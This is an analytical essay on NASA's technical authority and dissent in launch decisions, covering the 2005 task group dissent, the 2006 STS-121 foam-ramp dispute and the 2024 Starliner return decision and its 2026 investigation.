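Crippen and six other members wrote a much harsher assessment in an annex to the final report. They had seen the program ignore Roe's request to pause and check its computer models. They thought that judging the recommendations one at a time made NASA's work as a whole look better than it was.

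The first complaint from Crippen and colleagues was about a lack of rigor, by which they meant sticking to established engineering standards. They reported that at a design review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that "items don't have to be certified to fly," and nobody at the table objected. Two months later, another review used the ratio of the debris impact the orbiter could withstand to the impact it was likely to face. The program's rules required managers to rate the chance of an accident "infrequent," rather than the less likely "remote," if the ratio was below 1.5. One area of foam scored 1.1. Some participants still wanted to call the risk remote, and program managers then announced that 1.5 was only a guideline.

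The seven also objected to the phrase "best effort," which they heard often. They thought parts of NASA treated hard work as a substitute for meeting a requirement, and sometimes avoided writing a requirement down in case they could not meet it. This could weaken the technical authority, because a warrant holder can refuse a waiver only if there is a requirement to waive. The external tank project, for example, listed gaps in its testing in a separate document, partly to avoid needing waivers for them. Programs still requested some waivers, and there was a backlog of requests that April.

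The third complaint was that NASA kept setting launch dates it could not meet. The table lists the main dates from the annex and adds the actual wait until Discovery's launch on July 26, 2005.

| When NASA set the date | Planned launch | Planned wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2003 | July 21, 2003 | 146 days | 882 days |
| April 17, 2003 | October 1, 2003 | 167 days | 831 days |
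| May 22, 2003 | December 18, 2003 | 210 days | 796 days |
| July 29, 2003 | March 11, 2004 | 226 days | 728 days |
| October 6, 2003 | September 12, 2004 | 342 days | 659 days |
| March 9, 2004 | March 6, 2005 | 362 days | 504 days |
| October 29, 2004 | May 12, 2005 | 195 days | 270 days |
| April 29, 2005 | July 13, 2005 | 75 days | 88 days |

NASA's early launch dates were far too optimistic, and they came when engineers were choosing how to fix the shuttle. Crippen and colleagues wrote that the launch was constantly "only a few months away," although their table shows that NASA twice set a date almost a year ahead. Staff told the task group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years. For instance, NASA picked one tile-repair material because it would be available soon, even though nobody thought it was the best option.

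The dissent is also in tension with one of the 12 passing verdicts, the full group's finding that NASA's new planning tools should prevent undue schedule pressure. Crippen led the panel responsible for that assessment. The tools may have satisfied the recommendation without changing how senior managers chose launch dates. If so, the checklist had a weakness, because NASA could pass by having the tools even while launch dates were still distorting engineering decisions.

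Other members saw the same work differently. In their own notes in the final report of the Return to Flight Task Group, Joseph Cuzzupoli and Richard Kohrs said they were proud of NASA's managers and engineers. James Lloyd, a NASA safety official and nonvoting member of the group, wrote that NASA had consistently put safety ahead of cost and schedule. Lloyd was describing his own employer, and the seven admitted they were writing partly with hindsight. Their specific examples are more persuasive than either side's general impressions.

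### NASA's reply and the foam from Discovery's tank

The annex came out on August 17, 2005, eight days after Discovery landed. Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) reports that Griffin had asked the group to attach it to the report because leaving it out would have suggested that NASA did not want to hear criticism. He would not endorse it until NASA had considered all of the group's advice. William Readdy, who had led the return to flight, complained that NASA had not received the dissent with the group's findings before launch and that the dissenters had rewritten it after liftoff, which he called "second guessing in the extreme."

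The seven said they had written their observations before the launch. Both accounts could be true if they revised an earlier draft. Either way, the public did not see the harshest outside criticism until after the decision it concerned had been made.

Griffin also disputed their account of why the launch moved from May to July. The seven wrote that he had personally forced the program to treat ice from the tank as a serious danger and to add a heater to one of its oxygen lines. Griffin said the launch team had decided together, and that the story of his role was close to becoming an "urban legend." In neither account does a warrant holder stop the May launch. If the seven were right, the delay depended on having an Administrator who was an engineer and attended the technical reviews.

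During Discovery's launch, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound broke off a ramp that shielded the tank's cables and pipes from the airflow. The foam missed the orbiter. Malik (2005), in *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*, reported that engineers had expected the largest pieces to weigh about a tenth of a pound.

NASA had considered the danger from these ramps and left most of their foam in place. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Assessment of the CAIB Recommendations* explains that the ramps had shed foam on two early flights, but NASA had seen no further losses after changing the design and considered their record satisfactory. For about 30 percent of all shuttle missions, however, NASA had no pictures that could show whether the tank had lost foam, so the record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Before the Columbia accident, managers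 had also relied on past flights to justify accepting foam strikes.

Charles Daniel, one of the seven dissenters, identified the error in a separate note. NASA had never reproduced exactly how the foam came off Columbia's tank. It fixed the most probable cause and assumed that other kinds of failure would not happen because they never had. Daniel argued that without knowing the root cause, NASA had to deal with every way the foam might fail.

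The task group's warning in June that the tank "will always shed debris" was right, but neither the warning nor the group's "not met" finding stopped the launch. Some of the recommendations NASA did meet proved useful. New cameras recorded the foam loss, and Covey said NASA had been able to check the orbiter's heat protection in orbit for the first time. Because of the foam loss, NASA postponed the next shuttle flight from September until at least March 2006.

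### Handing over to the safety panel

The Return to Flight Task Group disbanded after its final report and asked the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to continue its work. Crippen and Amy Donahue, another of the dissenters, already belonged to both bodies. The task group wanted the panel to find out whether the technical authority was working as the Columbia board had intended, whether its separate funding was effective, how NASA was deciding on waivers, and whether the safety officials who could suspend an operation were willing to do so.

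This was a lot of work for nine people who met four times a year, and the task group admitted that it might be too much. It suggested that the panel could get help from other organizations, including the NESC and the technical authority. Both could supply useful data, but having the technical authority help assess its own performance would lose much of the benefit of outside review.

The panel praised the warrant system in 2005, and by 2007 it was praising the model that replaced it. It may have had good reasons to change its view, but it praised each design while NASA's leaders supported that design, so its praise is weak evidence that either one worked. Its report of open disagreement at shuttle meetings is more useful because it describes how people behaved. To judge the technical authority itself, the panel would have needed to track how often engineers refused individual waiver requests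 and what happened when the program appealed.

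## The 2006 launch approved over two objections

On June 17, 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, and Administrator Michael Griffin approved the launch anyway. The mission, STS-121, was the second since the Columbia accident. On the first, foam had again come off the tank, and NASA spent most of the following year deciding which foam to remove before the second. The launch is the best available test of dissent under the new system because both officials put their objections in writing and Griffin explained at length why he went ahead.

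### Foam around the brackets

Metal brackets on the outside of the external tank held two pressurization lines and a tray of electrical cables. Ice would form on bare brackets before launch, and it could break off and hit the orbiter. Workers therefore poured foam over each bracket and shaped it into an ice-frost ramp. According to NASA's *Return to Flight External Tank, ET-119*, the larger ramps were about two feet long and weighed 1.7 pounds, roughly as much as the piece of foam that fatally damaged Columbia.

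The ramps sat on top of foam already on the tank. The two kinds of foam differed in stiffness, so the cold of the liquid hydrogen put them under stress. Engineers dissected the ramps on a tank that NASA had filled twice and found cracks that ran through the lower foam and split it into layers near the aluminum skin. *STS-121 Flight Readiness Review* (Quiggle, 2006), the tank project's presentation, described how such flaws could make the tank shed foam. Gas might seep into a crack, condense against the cold tank and expand during the ascent. Air trapped in a gap could also push the foam outward as the pressure outside fell.

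Nobody could explain why the cracked ramps had not shed larger pieces. The heaviest known piece weighed about a tenth of a pound, but analysis suggested that pieces twice as heavy could come off.

The foam lost in 2005 had come from a different kind of ramp, a long wedge that shielded the cable tray and the lines from the airflow. NASA removed both wedges from Discovery's new tank, and with them 37 pounds of foam. This eliminated the biggest known hazard, but the ice-frost ramps became the largest remaining areas of hand-applied foam, and some of them were no longer shielded from the airflow.

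Engineers also tried to shrink the ice-frost ramps. In an April 2006 wind tunnel test, a blunter design lost large chunks of foam while the old design had only minor damage, according to Spaceflight Now's *Tank foam lost during shuttle wind tunnel test* (2006). NASA decided that month to fly the old ramps and keep working on a replacement. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut, opposed that decision too, according to Harwood's CBS News report *Reducing risk by reducing foam* (2006).

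Accounts of the dispute give the number of ramps as either 34 or 37. NASA's fact sheet listed 12 on the oxygen tank, 6 on the section between the tanks and 16 on the hydrogen tank. William Gerstenmaier, the headquarters official in charge of space operations, showed reporters a chart with 13, 7 and 17. The counts differ by one in each section, probably because of different ways of counting neighboring brackets. NASA's *Space Shuttle External Tank ET-128, STS-124* (2008) supports this explanation for the hydrogen tank, since its diagram has only 16 labels for 17 ramps because one label covers two positions.

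In *NASA's Next Shuttle to Fly Without Ice Frost Ramp Fix*, the external tank's chief engineer, Ken Welzyn, said that only the top four ramps on the hydrogen tank were a concern, because they warmed up at a point in the flight when loose foam could still damage the orbiter.

### A risk the program could not accept by itself

Everyone agreed that the worst outcome would be "catastrophic," so they argued about whether it was "infrequent," which the program could accept, or "probable" over the program's life, which it could not.

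A shuttle engineering board first recommended a rating of "infrequent." Bergin reported that the astronauts' directorate, mission operations and the Aerospace Corporation agreed, while Johnson's engineers and a group of propulsion engineers did not. Marshall's safety office abstained. Kennedy's technical authority, whose job was to provide independent judgment, was absent from the vote on whether the program could accept the risk without higher approval.

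Johnson's engineers had four main reasons for choosing "probable." The ramps shed foam on every flight, and some pieces were several times heavier than the orbiter's tiles could withstand. Nobody fully understood how the foam came off, so nobody could be sure it would come off at a harmless time. The flaw was in the design, so there were no controls to prevent it. Finally, they estimated the chance of damage beyond what the tiles could take at about 1 in 100.

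The propulsion engineers, who came from Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall, wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program" and called the risk unacceptable. Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* also describes a deeper objection from a safety panel at Marshall. The tank's limit for a piece of ramp foam was about 0.08 pounds. The panel said this figure was based on what the manufacturing process could achieve, not on what the orbiter could survive. It thought the safe limit might be nearer 0.004 pounds, although nobody had fully worked it out.

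If the panel was right, a tank that met every requirement could still destroy an orbiter. Under Griffin's April scheme, the technical authority had to vouch for the requirements themselves, and by the panel's account, nobody could honestly have vouched for this requirement.

Wayne Hale, now the shuttle's program manager, settled the rating at "probable." He told CBS Radio that this was "perhaps more dangerous than it actually is," and that he wanted to remind NASA to keep improving the tank, according to Harwood (2006), in *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*. Hale recommended flying, but by choosing a rating that did not let him accept the risk alone, he made sure that his superiors had to decide. The Columbia board had wanted a technical authority to restrain the program manager, but in this case part of that restraint came from the program manager's own choice of rating.

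Marshall's safety panel also believed that NASA needed a waiver to fly with this risk. But when a reporter asked after the review whether the dispute involved only an exception and no waiver, Gerstenmaier said yes. A technical authority could have refused a waiver request. Griffin would probably have reached the same decision on appeal, but the program would have had to name the requirement it could not meet, and someone would have had to overturn the refusal on the record.

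### Two votes against

The flight readiness review took place at Kennedy on June 16 and 17, and Gerstenmaier polled the members at the end. According to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), everyone was "go" except Scolese and O'Connor. The tank's project office at Marshall voted "go" on condition that NASA redesign the ramps as soon as possible. Gerstenmaier said the engineers had disagreed among themselves, and that it would be wrong to describe the dispute as engineers against managers.

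The certificate of flight readiness had a printed line saying that the signer concurred with the mission. Scolese and O'Connor both crossed it out before signing and wrote notes by hand. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle," and O'Connor gave the same reason (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). Both added that they did not intend to appeal.

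They explained their objections to reporters four days later. O'Connor feared that a large piece of foam might make a hole in the tiles that the crew could not repair well enough for re-entry, which would mean losing the orbiter. He thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable for the program. Scolese wanted NASA to fix the ramps first. Gerstenmaier confirmed that no shuttle had ever flown with a system NASA formally rated an unacceptable risk (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

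### Griffin's case for launching

Griffin began by disputing the rating. The shuttle had flown 114 times with ice-frost ramps, he said, and they had caused neither of its two losses. He therefore had trouble believing that they would probably cause one in the remaining 16 flights, though he gave no probability of his own.

On May 31, Hale had put the risk from ramp foam between 1 in 75 on the worst assumptions and 1 in 400 on better ones, and had called the shuttle as a whole "about a 1-in-100 vehicle" (Spaceflight Now, *Discovery passes launch debris review for July liftoff*, 2006). For foam loosened by cracks, the tank project's charts put the risk to the tiles between 1 in 75 and 1 in 125, and the risk to the wing's front panels at 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-75 figure assumed that the foam came off at the most dangerous time.

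Sensible people could disagree about the word "probable" because the chance of a loss depended on how many flights they counted. If that chance was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss was about 15 percent over 16 flights but 63 percent over 100. Griffin was thinking of the flights still to come, and a loss was unlikely over those. His appeal to the shuttle's history was weaker. Even if the ramps had a 1-in-100 chance of destroying the orbiter on each flight, 114 flights would pass without such a loss about one time in three, so the shuttle's record was compatible with the engineers' estimate.

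Griffin acknowledged that NASA did not understand the foam well. He told reporters that the computer models predicted a worse problem than the flights had shown, and called this "a red flag." But he thought the mismatch mainly meant that the models overstated the problem. NASA had reasoned similarly about the tank's other ramps before they shed foam in 2005.

The rest of his case had four premises and could hold even at 1 in 100, so he did not need to win the argument over the rating.

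**Griffin argued that foam threatened the orbiter rather than the crew.** He said a strike would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit and that any damage would become dangerous only during re-entry. Columbia's managers had not known about the hole in its wing, but Discovery's crew would inspect the heat protection with a sensor on a long boom, and the station's crew would photograph the orbiter as it approached. If they found damage, NASA would have time to decide what to do.

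**The crew could shelter on the space station.** NASA could decide on a rescue about ten days into the flight and launch the shuttle Atlantis roughly six weeks later, on August 21. The station could support everyone for about 82 days, which left a margin of about a month. Griffin also mentioned Russia's Soyuz capsules as a last resort.

The rescue plan had an obvious weakness, because Atlantis would fly with the same ramps as Discovery and O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change them. If foam had just crippled Discovery, NASA would also have good reason to think it had underestimated the danger to Atlantis. In *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, O'Connor called keeping nine people on the station "a real stress" and said, "It's not like you've brought them home yet."

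Griffin therefore went too far when he said NASA was not risking the crew, but the shelter did greatly reduce the risk. Suppose foam had a 1-in-100 chance of crippling the orbiter, and inspection, shelter and rescue together would fail one time in ten (an invented figure). The ramps would then add about 1 in 1,000 to the crew's risk of death, on a vehicle Hale already considered a 1-in-100 risk.

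**A delay would crowd the later flights.** Griffin wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. He feared that too much caution in 2006 might force NASA to fly six missions in the final year, when the pressure to take shortcuts would be greater. Launching also put the program itself at risk, because he said he would move to shut it down if it lost another orbiter, even if the crew was safe.

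Of his premises, this one was the most doubtful at the time. Sixteen flights in four years is four a year. Gerstenmaier hoped to have new ramps by the end of the year, so a reasonable guess for the delay was six months, which would have raised the rate to between four and five flights a year. Three days after the review, Hale told CBS Radio that NASA could finish by 2010 "with comfortable margin" and that he felt very little schedule pressure.

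Later events partly supported Griffin's argument. NASA did not fly modified ramps until October 2007. If it had grounded the shuttle until then, it would have needed almost six flights a year to finish by mid-2010, although engineers might have worked faster with the fleet on the ground. But the deadline was less firm than Griffin had assumed, since the last shuttle flew in July 2011.

**Changing the wedges and the ramps at the same time was also risky.** Removing the wedges was the largest aerodynamic change to the shuttle in 25 years, according to Hale. He wanted to fly the tank with that one change, measure how it behaved, and only then alter the ramps. If NASA changed both and something went wrong, engineers might not know which change was responsible. The failed wind tunnel test had also shown that a new ramp could be worse than the old one.

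This is a good reason not to rush a new ramp onto the tank. It is a weaker reason to launch in July, because NASA could have stayed on the ground and kept testing. But Gerstenmaier said that NASA could not be confident in any fix without understanding why the foam failed, and that new cameras might record when the foam came off. He said NASA "almost" needed to fly to get the data. Flying to get it would expose an orbiter, and to some extent its crew, to the hazard under study.

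### Why both men accepted the decision

Scolese and O'Connor agreed with Griffin's most important premise, that the risk to the crew was acceptable because the crew could shelter on the station. They told reporters so, and O'Connor believed everyone at the review thought the same. In a joint statement on June 19, the two men said NASA was accepting the risk to the orbiter "with its eyes wide open."

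O'Connor also thought that the right person had accepted the risk, because the program should not take it on its own authority but the Administrator could. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that he voted "no go" partly to ensure that the decision went to Griffin. Once it had, O'Connor saw no reason to "lie down in the flame trench or throw my badge down."

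Normally, a dissent at the readiness review would have led to another review at a higher level. Griffin was already in the room, so he heard the objections and accepted the risk before anyone signed the certificate, and the two votes against the launch did not delay it. Deciding on the spot saved time, but it also removed a pause in which people might have gathered more evidence or reconsidered.

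O'Connor's vote could therefore mean "do not launch" or "let the Administrator decide." He seems to have meant both. The distinction would have mattered a great deal if Griffin had been undecided, because he would have needed to know how strongly his safety chief opposed the flight. NASA could avoid this confusion by letting officials refer a risk to their superiors without voting against the launch, and by reserving "no go" for when they do not want the vehicle to fly.

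### The flight and the new ramps

Bad weather stopped launch attempts on July 1 and 2. After the second attempt, workers found a five-inch piece of foam on the launch platform. It had come from a crack near a bracket on the liquid oxygen line, and engineers decided the tank could fly as it was. Discovery lifted off on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. The *STS-121 Space Shuttle Mission Report* (Fricke, 2007) listed no anomalies for the external tank.

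Foam next to one ice-frost ramp came off during the ascent. According to NASA's *Preparing the External Tank, ET-118* (2006), the piece came off more than 135 seconds into the flight, broke up as it separated, and weighed less than the quarter-pound limit for that area. NASA planned to fly the old ramps on the next two missions and change them in 2007.

The safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right, because it was very likely under either estimate of the risk. Discovery had a 98.7 percent chance of avoiding the loss of the orbiter if the risk was 1 in 75, and a 99.75 percent chance if it was 1 in 400. The flight did provide good evidence that the tank could survive without the wedges, the change NASA had set out to test, and it gave engineers new pictures and measurements.

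NASA first flew modified ramps in October 2007, on STS-120. Workers had changed the foam on 14 of the ramps on the hydrogen tank that engineers had dissected to find the cracks. NASA saw no debris come from them. For STS-124 in 2008, it redesigned all 17 ramps, with a different foam at the base, rounded corners on the brackets and sealed holes where gas might leak in. Ice-frost ramps never destroyed an orbiter, but NASA's decision to replace them suggests that Scolese and O'Connor were right about the design, though not necessarily about the launch.

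### Did the system work?

Griffin later presented the case as a success for NASA's governance, and a good deal of evidence supports him. The engineers who worried about Columbia had mostly confided in colleagues. In 2006 the chief engineer and the safety chief told the Administrator directly that they opposed the launch, wrote their opposition on the certificate and then explained it to reporters. Mike Leinbach, the launch director, had attended these reviews since the early 1990s and called this one the best for people speaking their minds. The crossed-out lines on the certificate are stronger evidence than this praise, which came from participants in the meeting.

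Critics could reply that NASA had learned to listen to objections without letting them change anything. Griffin openly considered schedule in his decision, although the Columbia board had recommended an independent technical authority to keep schedule out of technical judgments. He also told reporters that the chief engineer and the safety chief had a duty to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice." The NESC's role is to give advice, but NASA was supposed to need these two officials' agreement.

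The timing also supports the critics. Doering (2006) presented the shuttle's systems engineering on June 16, the first day of the meeting. One chart in the presentation, *STS-121 Flight Readiness Review*, recorded that senior management had already decided to accept the ramp risk for a limited number of flights. NASA had in effect made the choice in April, when it sent Discovery's tank toward launch with the old ramps. By June the shuttle was on the pad, no replacement design existed, and agreeing with Scolese and O'Connor would have meant months of delay. Their objection might have had more influence in April, when NASA was still choosing between designs.

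Griffin told the critics that if NASA launched only when everybody agreed, it would not need an Administrator: "We just make sure that no one is unhappy." That is a strong argument against giving every member of the review a veto, but it is less convincing against giving a veto to two senior officials whom NASA had appointed to judge whether the engineering was sound and the risk acceptable.

On the evidence, Griffin's decision was defensible because the crew could shelter on the station. Without that option his case would have been much weaker, and he admitted that he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on board. The schedule argument was a poor substitute for that protection, and he should have relied on it less.

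The dispute does not show whether an objection could stop a launch, because neither man pressed his objection that far. The harder case would arise if the chief engineer and the safety chief believed the crew would probably die and refused to sign, but the Administrator still wanted to fly.

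## Technical authority over a company's spacecraft

In 2006, NASA officials argued over a spacecraft that NASA owned. After the last shuttle landed in 2011, NASA began buying rides to the space station for its astronauts from companies. NASA still set safety requirements, but a company owned the hardware, employed most of the engineers who understood it and held much of the data. In the summer of 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should come home in a Boeing capsule that had thruster failures on the way up. It brought the capsule back empty, against Boeing's advice.

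### Buying rides instead of spacecraft

In 2014, NASA's Commercial Crew Program awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon. The companies own the vehicles and NASA pays for transportation, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA Office of Inspector General's summary of its 2026 audit. NASA wanted two suppliers so that one could fly if the other had to stop.

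Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays the difference when the work costs more than it expected. Boeing's extra costs on Starliner had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). This arrangement protects taxpayers, but it also changes who pays when a NASA engineer wants another test. NASA would have paid for it on the shuttle, but on Starliner the engineer may be asking Boeing to spend its own money, and Boeing can ask where the contract requires the test.

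NASA also had less say in the design. Its early agreements with the companies were Space Act Agreements, which are legally binding but omit many requirements of an ordinary government contract (NASA OIG, 2013). Investigators later wrote that NASA's teams could not give feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the comments they did submit (quoted in Zimmerman, *NASA on Starliner*).

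Before a company can begin regular crewed flights, NASA must certify that its vehicle meets the agency's requirements for carrying people. If the vehicle doesn't meet a requirement, the company can request a variance, which is similar to a waiver. The company also submits hazard reports for NASA's approval. The inspector general found that NASA was slow to rule on both variance requests and hazard reports (Edwards, 2016, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Continues to Face Technical, Safety Review Challenges*).

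NASA also decides whether its own astronauts board the spacecraft. It may have to negotiate with Boeing over a new valve, but it can keep a crew off the capsule without Boeing's permission. That power is very strong, provided NASA's engineers know enough about the vehicle to tell when to use it. In the hypothetical valve case, they knew that the seals leaked after about 250 cycles. With a purchased spacecraft, that figure might be in a supplier's files instead.

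### What NASA accepted before launch

Starliner consists of a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which the crew module discards before re-entry. Both have small thrusters for steering. Thrusters failed on each of Starliner's two uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's later investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), found that even before the first flight, tests had indicated that the heat around the thrusters "could exceed qualification limits," the limits within which engineers had shown that the thrusters worked. Administrator Jared Isaacman told staff that inquiries into the two flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause, or had accepted a fault as unexplained.

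Before either company flew a crew, NASA's Office of Inspector General warned that NASA was letting the companies postpone or change demonstrations planned for their uncrewed flights. It listed this among the factors that might make a serious failure more likely.

By the spring of 2024 Starliner was ready for its first crewed test, but it was leaking helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. Managers decided the leak was small enough to fly with. Engineers also discovered a design flaw dating from early development. NASA required Starliner to be able to make the engine burn that brings it out of orbit even after two failures, and it could not always do so. As with Columbia's booster ring, engineers had found a missed requirement close to launch.

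NASA also accepted the risk of more thruster problems. The investigators wrote that NASA did so without resolving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks."

That finding matters for the technical authorities because NASA's general rules required them to concur on residual risks to safety, and they can judge a risk properly only if it is described accurately. An engineer who is told that a thruster may occasionally drop out and that others can take over could reasonably agree to fly. The same engineer might not agree if told that heat may disable several thrusters at once, because the backups would then offer much less protection.

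The schedule made a long redesign hard to propose. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, according to The Space Review. Isaacman counted more than 30 launch attempts and blamed them for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (WLRN, 2026). Crippen and colleagues had found in the shuttle program that a launch date that always seems near discourages slower, better fixes.

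The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had asked NASA before the flight about a possible conflict between the agency's responsibility for risk and Boeing's interests. NASA assured the panel, according to The Spokesman-Review, that everyone understood who was responsible for what, but the events of that summer showed that they did not.

### Five thrusters on the way to the station

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off on June 5, 2024, for a test flight of about ten days. As they approached the station, five of the service module's thrusters stopped working. The capsule's software had stopped using them because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside its set limits, but the thrusters had not broken, according to Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*.

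Starliner could no longer move forward toward the station and had less control over where its nose pointed. Flight controllers and the crew got four of the five failed thrusters working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators supported the decision to keep trying to dock, since backing away or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse.

Starliner's crew could shelter on the station, as Griffin had planned for Discovery's crew in 2006, but only if they could reach it, and the thrusters that failed were the ones they needed to get there.

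### The decision to return the capsule empty

Once the astronauts were on the station, NASA could take its time. According to NASA, engineers at White Sands in New Mexico fired a thruster under conditions like those of the approach, and then under more demanding versions of the trip home. Investigators later considered the most probable causes to be that some of the oxidizer had turned to vapor and that Teflon parts in the valves had bulged and restricted its flow (SpaceQ, 2026). Heat contributed to both problems, and the trip home would heat the thrusters again.

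Columbia's mission management team had met only five times in sixteen days, whereas Starliner's met too often. It published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it decided how the crew would get home. Technical teams told the investigators that they did not have enough time to study the data.

Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew back safely. NASA and Boeing evaluated risk differently, and some people felt that NASA was having to prove the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Because the cause of the failures was still uncertain, the burden of proof would determine whether Wilmore and Williams rode home in Starliner or waited for another capsule.

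NASA took the question to an agency-level readiness review, above the Commercial Crew Program. On August 24, Administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return without its crew. NASA's officials were unanimous. According to The Space Review, Steve Stich, the program's manager, later acknowledged "some tension in the room" but said it had not been a "yelling screaming kind of meeting."

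Nelson had final authority, but he did not have to settle an appeal because his officials agreed. If the program had wanted to bring the crew home in Starliner, the engineering, safety or health authority could have refused to concur and sent the dispute to higher officials. The NESC could contribute analysis, but its approval was not required. *We failed them* does not record how each authority voted or what the NESC advised, so it is unclear from that account whether one of them or the test results changed the program's position.

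Starliner left the station on September 6 and landed safely in New Mexico. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon the following March, after 286 days in space.

During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew module failed to fire. Only one other thruster could do the same job, and the investigators wrote that losing it too "would have resulted in a loss of crew." Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two had a 1-in-50 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail in one descent in 2,500, but once the first had failed, the chance of losing both would rise to 1 in 50. The investigators' leading theory was corrosion, which could affect both thrusters, so even 1 in 2,500 would have understated the risk.

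NASASpaceflight (2026) treated this failure as confirmation that NASA had made the right choice, but it is only partial confirmation. A crew would have landed safely, and NASA had worried mainly about the service module's thrusters, which are separate. Still, nobody understood Starliner's propulsion well enough to know what else might go wrong, and the failure does support that more general reason for keeping the crew off.

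### What the investigators found

NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025. The team finished its report that November, and Isaacman released it on February 19, 2026. "The most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware," he said, but decision-making and leadership. Isaacman has flown twice on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor, and was criticizing decisions made under a predecessor. But the team finished before he took office, so his history does not explain its findings.

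The investigators named three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off contract left it knowing too little about the spacecraft.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough.
- The Commercial Crew Program put the success of its suppliers ahead of technical rigor.

The last of these resembles the Columbia board's 2003 finding that the shuttle's program manager could trade safety for schedule. The Commercial Crew Program had its own stake in launching Starliner, even though the spacecraft was Boeing's. The program wanted two working suppliers, and witnesses described a belief that its managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

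Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, disagrees with the emphasis on NASA's contract. He argues that SpaceX had the same freedom and produced a capsule that works, so the problem was Boeing, and NASA should stop buying from companies that do poor work. The comparison shows that a hands-off contract need not lead to a bad spacecraft, but it is less helpful for deciding how closely NASA should check a spacecraft. NASA OIG concluded that NASA was at first overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space flight. If NASA relaxes its checks for suppliers it trusts, it may not learn that it trusted the wrong one until a crew is on board.

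The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some said "strong personalities" at Boeing and in the program presented data so optimistically that it felt like lobbying. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill." Others recalled yelling in meetings, which is hard to reconcile with Stich's description, although he may have been talking only about the final discussions. They were recalling events from months earlier, but several people brought up the unprofessional behavior without being asked.

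According to SpaceQ, NASA staff outside the program felt shut out of critical decisions, while the program felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Both complaints are believable, because a program can receive far more comments than it can use and still leave out the people whose agreement it needs. Requiring those people's approval at a defined point would help with both problems.

The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), published a year before the investigators' findings, described open retaliation for raising a safety concern as "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA. The investigators found that leaders seemed dismissive of dissent. Even without openly retaliating, a manager can discourage an engineer from speaking up again by treating the first objection as a nuisance. Formal dissent gives that engineer a way to appeal, but using it in the middle of a mission, against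 people the engineer will see again the next day, takes determination.

Although none of the three root causes was a lack of technical authority, the investigators found that overlapping roles among the Commercial Crew Program, the space station program and Boeing left it unclear who had the authority to decide. That confusion also weakens a technical authority, which has to know who is proposing to accept a risk to be able to refuse it. According to NASA, the safety panel's next annual report, released the same month as the investigation, listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, along with its workforce, budgets and way of buying spacecraft.

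### A mishap that NASA did not declare

Isaacman also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. A mishap is Type A if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed vehicle, or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight, with some exceptions. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a recent wheels-up landing of a NASA research plane that hurt nobody. SpacePolicyOnline reported that Starliner's costs exceeded the $2 million threshold about a hundredfold.

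If NASA had declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked, responsibility for the investigation would have moved up to the agency's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that without a declaration it had been unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Many staff came to believe that their only purpose was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

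The Columbia board wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA had technical authorities in 2024, but it did not open a mishap investigation when five thrusters failed and the spacecraft temporarily lost control.

The inspector general's auditors noted that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight, and blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. Isaacman said that concern for the Starliner program's reputation had influenced the decision, according to ArcaMax. Both explanations are probably right, since a vague rule makes it easier to choose the less embarrassing classification. The safety panel recommended that NASA require a prompt declaration after any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft, SpaceQ reported. Such a rule would help only if someone outside the program could make the declaration.

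### Data and money NASA could have used

The June 30, 2026 audit suggests that NASA was partly responsible for its own lack of information. NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from failures in Boeing's flight-simulator training, but it did not use it and so never fully analyzed the failures. It also accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules. An engineer with full technical authority could still have approved the flight without seeing evidence that NASA was entitled to request.

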